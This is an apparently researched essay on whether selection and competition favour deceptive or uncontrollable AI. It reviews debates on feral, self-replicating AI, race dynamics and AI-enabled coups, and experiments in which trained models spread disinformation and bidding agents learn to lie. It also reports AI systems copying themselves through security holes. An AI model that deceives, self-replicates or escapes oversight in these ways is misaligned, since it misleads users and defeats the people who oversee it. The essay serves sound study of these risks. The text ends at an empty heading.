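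Airline passengers have a special reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas someone who buys an AI agent may profit from shortcuts that harm strangers. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since people who live near a reactor can't protect themselves by switching electricity suppliers. Boudry credits nuclear power's safety record mainly to public fear of radiation, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety. If he is right, the record is better evidence that safety comes from political pressure than that it comes from the market.

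Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate for two reasons, one of which is its range of uses. Regulators of reactors can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core. AI can go wrong in far more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and regulators may not anticipate them all. Still, Boudry and Friederich don't see why a wide range of uses would favour selfishness. They expect it to expose AI systems to more tests and safety requirements.

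The other reason is that engineers understand how aircraft and reactors work, but not much of what happens inside a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing of DNA, yet they still produced tame animals, despite an occasional nasty surprise such as a variety of potato that turned poisonous. However, a potato can't tell when someone is testing it, and an AI system that can is much harder to breed safely.

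### Going feral

This argument is reassuring only as long as people control reproduction. When domesticated animals escape and breed on their own, they go feral, and blind selection takes over again. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, notes that domestication can leave animals and plants poorly equipped for life in the wild, yet some go feral anyway.

The AI equivalent would be systems that copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if the copies also varied, many generations of this could produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They cite a scenario imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the "ultimate soldier" by having millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory and letting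 the winners reproduce.

They think an AI that redesigned itself would be different because it would plan its successors, perhaps far better than human engineers can, rather than evolve blindly. They doubt that a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. But an AI that plans its own evolution is as much outside human control as a feral one. If there were several such systems, competition could also constrain them, as Hendrycks thinks it constrains companies, with each choosing whatever successors kept it ahead of the others.

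The article changed both authors' minds a little. Friederich, who had been more worried about AI than Boudry, became less worried about evolution, though not about other dangers. Boudry began to take the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026, researchers debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* about AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They call such systems evolvable AI and think current research may soon produce them.

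They separate breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, writes that such worlds produce parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception when nobody directs them.

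Those programs were very simple, so evolved systems don't need superhuman intelligence to cause trouble. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the example of the rabies virus in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The virus has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

Müller and colleagues don't think breeding AI is safe either. In their view, breeders chose animals for traits such as the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, which didn't affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. People can control other species because they have more of that ability, and each improvement in AI narrows their advantage. This account leaves out docility, which breeders did select for and which made animals easier to control. The question for AI is then whether developers can improve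 docility as fast as they improve intelligence.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million self-copying programs are loose on the internet, along with one variant that hides better. In each generation, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary programs but only 90% of the hidden kind, and every survivor leaves 20 copies. On average, the ordinary population shrinks to a fifth of its size each generation while the hidden one doubles. After six generations there are 64 of each. The defenders have cut the total from a million to 128, but half of the remaining programs are the hidden kind, which continues to double each generation.

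### How close AI is to going feral

Boudry answered in his essay and then in a shorter letter to the journal, published in July. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. They see research "edging closer" to an ecosystem and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that modify their own code. Boudry replies that none of these agents has reproduced in the wild and that they get to reproduce by doing well on coding tests that people chose, which makes the system an unusually automated breeding programme.

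He also denies that greater intelligence must erode control, since chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But in their 2025 article, Boudry and Friederich themselves expected developers to build AI systems that understand their own situation, because such systems would be more powerful. Chess programs are poor evidence about how controllable those systems would be, because chess programs have no information about their operators.

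The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues think the spread of these models looks more like ecology than husbandry, because many people select them for their own purposes. Even if a company selects its model for docility, a platform using it may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking others. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of people who bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan. He thinks their different tastes should pull AI in different directions, making any single type, such as a selfish one, less likely to take over. Some users will breed harmful systems, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but he attributes that harm to human aims rather than blind evolution.

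Differences in users' tastes only help prevent a trait from spreading if users disagree about that trait. Some users want a witty agent and others a terse one, but nearly all want an agent that finishes the job. If bending rules helps an agent do that, thousands of separate choices could favour rule-bending even if no user wants it for its own sake.

Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through someone's malice, but he doesn't think this would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects people to use domesticated AI to hunt down feral AI. In the example above, the result would depend on whether the defenders found a better method while only a few hundred hidden programs were left or after there were millions again.

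### Precaution and its costs

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or exploited security holes to copy themselves without permission. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could let an ecosystem scenario begin.

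Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also kill people. By his account, misplaced caution about nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Several countries also suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is more open to an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms, the kind his opponents have in mind. The Rio wording doesn't settle the matter, because judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" requires some estimate of how likely the danger is.

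They disagree more specifically about testing. Müller and colleagues say that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, a failure that happens once in a million tasks has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests. If the system then does ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but points out that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. But unlike a breeder's mistake, which affects one litter at a time, a developer's mistake is in every copy of the system from the first day.

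They also dispute whether today's AI systems deceive people. Boudry says language models only appear to, because they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a treacherous AI as readily as a love story. A moth's false markings help its genes spread, but he sees no similar benefit to a language model from deceiving the people who use it. This is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models. If getting caught lowers fitness, a model that deceives undetected has an advantage over one that gets caught, since developers are more likely to keep it and build on it.

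Boudry's remaining argument, about time, was a reply to Müller and colleagues, who had asked whether AI was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment". He said that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been under human control for its whole history. They answered that what they had meant was that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. AI may also need far less time to evolve than a virus. Müller and colleagues note that AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

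### Controlling AI reproduction

Both sides would restrict self-replicating AI, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing such agents into the wild. Müller and colleagues go much further and want central human control over AI reproduction, which their institute's statement says has to be "absolute and complete". They would also treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Control that strict would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, since no authority can take back copies people have already downloaded.

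Boudry and Friederich want people to keep control over which AI systems are copied, distributed or withdrawn, guided by an overall plan for AI development. Their examples from aviation and nuclear power also support regulation and liability laws that make safety profitable. These measures would leave competition in place but change what it rewards, whereas Hendrycks wants to end the competitive pressure.

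None of this tells a regulator which AI systems to inspect. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal in July, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models.
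- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement or sales.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or other channels.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would allow an agent's release only if it can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and only if it passes shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. They call these requirements thresholds, but most are prohibitions, and none sets a limit on variation or inheritance. A regulator could still apply them. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, so under these rules its developers could keep running it in a sealed environment but could not let it rent its own servers.

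## The case for letting competition continue

Boudry and Friederich would let AI companies keep competing, provided that customers, regulators and courts reward safety. Others defend competition more strongly, arguing that a country that slows down hands its lead to a less careful rival, that coordination concentrates power, that delay causes deaths, or that humans have no special claim to remain in charge. Some critics add that plans to slow AI down amount to regulatory capture or break antitrust law. Only the argument about delay counts against every agreement that slows AI, and even the philosopher who has worked it out in most detail would accept some pauses. The other arguments count against particular kinds of coordination.

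### National advantage

American officials usually put this argument briefly. The Trump administration named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In September 2026, while the heads of the leading American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes these statements and replies to them.

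Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in a 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to speed up AI research until they became superintelligent, far surpassing humans at nearly everything. He argued that the first country to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, and that if it were a dictatorship, its rule might never end.

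Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead could give a country time for safety work. If making a superintelligence safe takes six extra months, a country that is twelve months ahead can do that work and still finish first, but a country that is one month ahead can't. He thought a large lead could also let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a better argument than the slogans because it explains how going faster now might allow more caution later.

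Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human goals. China would also have to accept falling behind without attacking. A government that expects to lose for good has a reason to attack first, perhaps by striking data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. They don't think war is certain, because both countries have nuclear weapons, and because leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it. But those leaders might change their minds once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself, and the plan depends on their not attacking at that point.

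Both countries might also lose the race if the resulting superintelligence pursued its own goals, whichever of them built it. Racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, makes both sides more secretive and tempts programmers to loosen restraints.

It isn't clear that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious public sign of it. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were in an all-out race. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that might be secret, and China could start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

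The national-advantage argument is strong against restraint by one side alone but much weaker against joint restraint. If both countries stopped for a year, a country that was six months ahead would still be six months ahead afterward. The objection then becomes that the other side might cheat, and its strength depends on how well each country can check on the other. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI fail, because it would help whichever country finished first.

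### Concentration of power

An agreement to end the race needs an enforcer, and the enforcer could be dangerous too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises this worry in his essay *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge, such as open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack.

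He thinks the risk often comes from the centre. For example, he says government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He expects AI safety laws to exempt the armed forces of whichever government passes them. That would leave a large gap in the laws, because he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

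Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could exploit such a position in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to a single person. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army later used, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a few insiders. All of this would be easier if one project were far ahead of the rest.

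Hendrycks and colleagues raised the possibility of developing general-purpose AI in one joint international project. This would end the race, but a serious objection is that nobody outside the project would have comparable AI systems with which to resist the people who ran it.

Competition doesn't reliably keep power dispersed. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, the winner of the race will hold the kind of power that people fear a central authority would have. Rendall and colleagues make this point against Aschenbrenner, arguing that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

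Spreading AI development across many developers also protects less against accidents than against abuse of power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single, equally careful developer. Having ten developers is safer only if the other nine can usually contain the damage.

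Whether they can depends on whether defence is easier than attack, which is why Buterin stresses defensive technology. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI without strengthening defences. Where attack is easier, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. He adds that decentralising AI in this way doesn't adequately address the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

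Buterin would accept a lot of coordination. He would begin with legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army.

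The three bodies would hold a great deal of power, but they could only stop AI, not use it against anyone. Buterin rejects Aschenbrenner's plan because it would have one country impose limits on another, while his own plan would bind everyone equally. He sees his pause as a stopgap because he expects work that needs a supercomputer to run on a laptop about five years later.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend shared rules, including audits for secret loyalties and access to frontier systems for several independent parties. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a good reason not to merge rival projects or give a single authority exclusive use of the best systems, but it gives projects that stay separate little reason to refuse common safety rules.

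### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits and could harm the economy in the meantime. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US output next year. A sharp slowdown would hurt many people besides the companies' shareholders.

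The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts the lives lost to delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could have prevented those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

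In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

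Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In that case, a launch that is certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would be worthwhile under the model if the other three each lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, so expected years of life can't be all that matters.

A better model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to wait is

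t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it declines. The death rates before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, are 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r of about 0.105), the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. In both cases the wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about as many lives would be lost by waiting as would be saved.

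However, 2.5% is much too high. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people die at a constant rate, but real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate and a starting risk of 20%, it is best under the formula to wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes around 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be a little shorter if the calculation included the aging of today's population. So even if only people alive today count, the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears in Bostrom's model.

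The optimal wait also depends on Bostrom's other assumptions. In the example with a 20% risk, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before it raises the wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately.

Bostrom's largest omission is deliberate. He leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. When he counted them more than twenty years earlier, he reached a very different answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still put reducing risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. A utilitarian who cares about all possible lives should therefore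 accept that delay to lower the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point.

By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. In the 2026 model, with the risk at 18.6%, the same delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, so the difference isn't simply a change of mind. People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree completely about delay, depending on how much weight they give to people who may never exist.

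The later paper doesn't oppose every pause either. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that he would move quickly until AI systems are capable enough to matter most, then often pause for months or a few years before using them widely, because researchers learn more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. A leading developer could use its lead to pause, much as Aschenbrenner suggested for a country. But Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. He can also imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors in the biggest data centres.

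Bostrom has more doubts about broad or early pauses. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary halt could also turn into a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

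### Succession

A few people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humans. Commentators often attribute this view to Google's co-founder Larry Page and to the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. Page's opinion is known mainly through Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who have described a private argument in which Page defended digital life as the next stage of evolution. Hendrycks reports Schmidhuber's remark that it is okay for humans to lose their place as the crown of creation, which expresses acceptance more than enthusiasm.

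Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, suggests in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* that people regard AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step". If it is, he thinks they should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This alone doesn't make him a successionist, because a next step need not replace the one before.

He went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that people can choose to regard such AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

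The comparison with offspring gives the view much of its appeal. Good parents don't try to control their descendants forever, and they are glad if their children surpass them. If a mind is valuable because of its experiences and achievements, it seems arbitrary to insist that future minds be human. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

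But something can be inevitable, or favoured by evolution, without being good. Hendrycks expects competition to favour deceptive, power-seeking agents, and few parents would want a child like that. The fittest systems might also not have experiences, in which case nobody would enjoy the future they inherited. Anyone who hopes for worthy successors should therefore care a great deal about which AIs win, and has a reason to slow the competition long enough to choose.

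Sutton's first step also assumes that coordination will fail, which is what its supporters hope to prevent. If rivals could agree on limits, the rest of his argument would no longer make succession inevitable. He could reply that the limits would have to hold forever, while a single lapse might end them. Martin finds a similar fatalism in the AI industry, where many people believe that whatever can be invented eventually will be. On that view, a permanent ban is hopeless, but slowing down still makes sense if it gives people enough time to put safeguards in place.

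Sutton objects to centralised control based on fear, but he wants what he calls "decentralized cooperation". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes this as people or machines with different goals working together to their mutual benefit. Rival developers who agreed to test their systems before release, because each was safer if the others did the same, would fit that description fairly well.

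## Evidence on whether competition favours deceptive or self-serving AI

Hendrycks and his critics argued mostly from examples in biology and industry. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution published soon after Hendrycks's paper. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who had put the chance of doom above 80%, had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

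Cowen wanted a model to include two simple ideas. First, people, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can offer AIs contracts. An employer who can't watch a worker can still pay by results. A worker who doesn't mind risk could even pay the employer a fixed fee and keep all the profit above it, so the worker would gain from every improvement. An AI that did mind risk would do too little under such a contract, but people would stop investing in one that did nothing.

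Both ideas depend on people being able to tell good work from bad. An assistant can please its user by being useful or by flattering them, and paying by results fails if the agent can fake the results. Several experiments and models since 2023 are relevant to this problem, though none follows a population of AI systems over many generations in a real market.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

The best-known market case began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that paying customers protested so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. Some of them had grown attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing.

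OpenAI (2026) said in January that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and a choice of tones such as "Friendly". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, after making those changes and when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

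This looks like a small step of selection for models that users become attached to. The models differed in warmth, users' affection kept the warmer one, GPT-4o, available for six more months, and OpenAI built some of the qualities they liked into its successors. But people made every decision, and the outcome depended on which evidence of demand OpenAI used. It restored GPT-4o in response to protests and later withdrew it on the basis of usage. The usage figure may understate the model's appeal because it seems to cover all users, although only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o after its return.

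As GPT-4o's retirement approached, some users built their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Software developers could still use the original through OpenAI's programming interface, though that access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The campaign to save the model was still active in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the trained model without the data or methods behind it. If OpenAI agreed, it could no longer decide how long GPT-4o lasted or who altered it, and users' attachment would have helped a model spread beyond its developer's control.

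Flattery may not explain all of the protest. Blake (*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, November 2026) reported similar complaints about the retirement of a much later model, which some users preferred to its replacement. People may simply dislike losing a tool they know well. Selection for familiarity would favour whatever model people already use, whether or not it flatters them.

### Training models to win an audience

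El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, directly to please an audience. The models wrote two versions each of sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, picked the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model further on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

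The training brought modest gains. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
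| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly by small absolute amounts. The 14% increase in misrepresentation that El and Zou report for Llama, for example, is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from 17 to 49. The only rate that fell was Llama's disinformation on social media, which dropped by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular.

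Misbehaviour and success were only loosely connected. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won just 50.5% of the time, so the extra falsehoods gave it almost no advantage. Perhaps any further training on a model's own pitches makes it less careful with facts. Training a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches would help test this. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of life story, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

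Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, El and Zou asked them which description would make them more likely to buy, and gave them no reason to check whether the descriptions were true.

The experiment shows how training changes individual models, not how selection acts over generations of models, because the audience chose between messages rather than models. El and Zou also made audience approval the only criterion. They could have removed misleading messages before training with the kind of check they ran afterwards, though they warn that no single check catches everything. Companies can also limit what models are trained to do. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training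 for sales or engagement.

### Agents that revise their own strategies

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents work out for themselves how to win bidding contests. Each of the 50 contests has a client and two bidders whose true abilities don't quite fit the job. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but needs $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A separate GPT-4o auditor compares their statements with the truth. After a contest, a bidder reflects on the result and rewrites its instructions.

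Ying and colleagues tested six models. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after it revised its strategy, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously and is "evolutionarily stable".

The results don't show that deception is evolutionarily stable. Before any revision, the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of contests, so the process strengthened a tendency they already had. Each agent also revised its instructions only once. To test for stability, researchers would have to introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and see whether honesty spreads.

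The win rates are also puzzling because, before revision, the two bidders together won only about a tenth of the contests, although the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. Some of the later improvement may have come from the bidders learning to address what the client had asked for.

A smaller experiment compared three kinds of guidance, using ten contests and three models that were allowed to deceive. Under neutral guidance, agents could reflect freely. Under honesty guidance, they were told that being caught lying would ruin their reputation, and under deception guidance, they were told to put winning above ethics. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest under honesty guidance, so agents could win without being encouraged to deceive.

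Even under honesty guidance, about 40% of turns still contained a falsehood, roughly half the rate that Gemini and Qwen reached under neutral guidance. Gemini and Kimi K2 also made more false claims in those turns, with 5.3 to 5.4 per contest, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues describe this as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of false claims.

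Deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. Agents developed a strategy in one contest and then used it in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after guidance to deceive. Qwen won six after guidance to be honest, a difference of only three contests.

One finding supports Hendrycks's worry that AIs might come to deceive themselves. Agents given neutral or honesty guidance recognised all of their own falsehoods when they later assessed their behaviour, but Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of theirs after deception guidance. Asking agents whether they have lied may therefore be least reliable for those that have learned to lie most.

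"Evolution" is only an analogy here, since each agent rewrites its own instructions and none reproduces. The clients choose on promises alone and never find out whether the shop opened on time, whereas a real client could pay on delivery, as in Cowen's contracts, or ask previous customers. Those safeguards work well for a website, but less well for work whose faults take years to appear or harm someone other than the client.

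### Tests as a form of selection

Developers do test their systems, and Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when imperfect tests decide which systems they build on. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs". A belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that score better leave more copies, in proportion to

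e^(βF)

where F is the test score and β is the strength of selection. With β = 5, for example, a model that scores 0.2 higher than another leaves e¹, or about 2.7, times as many copies.

The quality of the test is the correlation ρ between how good beliefs look and how good they are. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The average share of deceptive beliefs started at 25% when the test was uninformative (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ was 0.8, and zero when the test was perfect. Selection with an uninformative test then raised the share from 25% to about 35%. Even when ρ was 0.8, deceptive beliefs took over in some runs.

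Stronger selection made populations settle faster but barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the range Eicher tried. In these simulations, whether the test measures the right thing matters much more than the strength of selection, which Hendrycks treats as the main remaining question.

Eicher's most alarming figure comes from a version with benign, neutral and deceptive clusters of beliefs, where only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster but about 32% of the final population were deceptive. The share didn't really triple, because the two percentages count different things. The 32% includes every belief that looks good and does harm, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster is centred close to zero, so some of its beliefs fit that description from the beginning.

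Under strong selection, adding mutation, which occasionally swaps an inherited belief for a new one, raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, moving from weak to strong selection lowered the average true value from −0.058 to −0.083, so the models did slightly more harm while looking better on the test.

Eicher then tried several remedies. On its own, rewriting the test to target deceptive beliefs common among successful models lowered average true value. An evaluator that became better at judging true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no detectable loss in test scores. Since Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

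Eicher's simulation shows selection in an invented population. It is a useful reply to the view that AI stays safe as long as humans control the selection, because humans choose the criterion throughout and still end up with harmful models. Harmful beliefs spread because they score well, without any model needing to scheme. But the simulation leaves out most of the ways people discover mistakes. In reality, a harmful system may lead to complaints, lawsuits and recalls. The simulation's assumptions are more realistic for harm that stays hidden or falls on outsiders.

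### When helping humans pays

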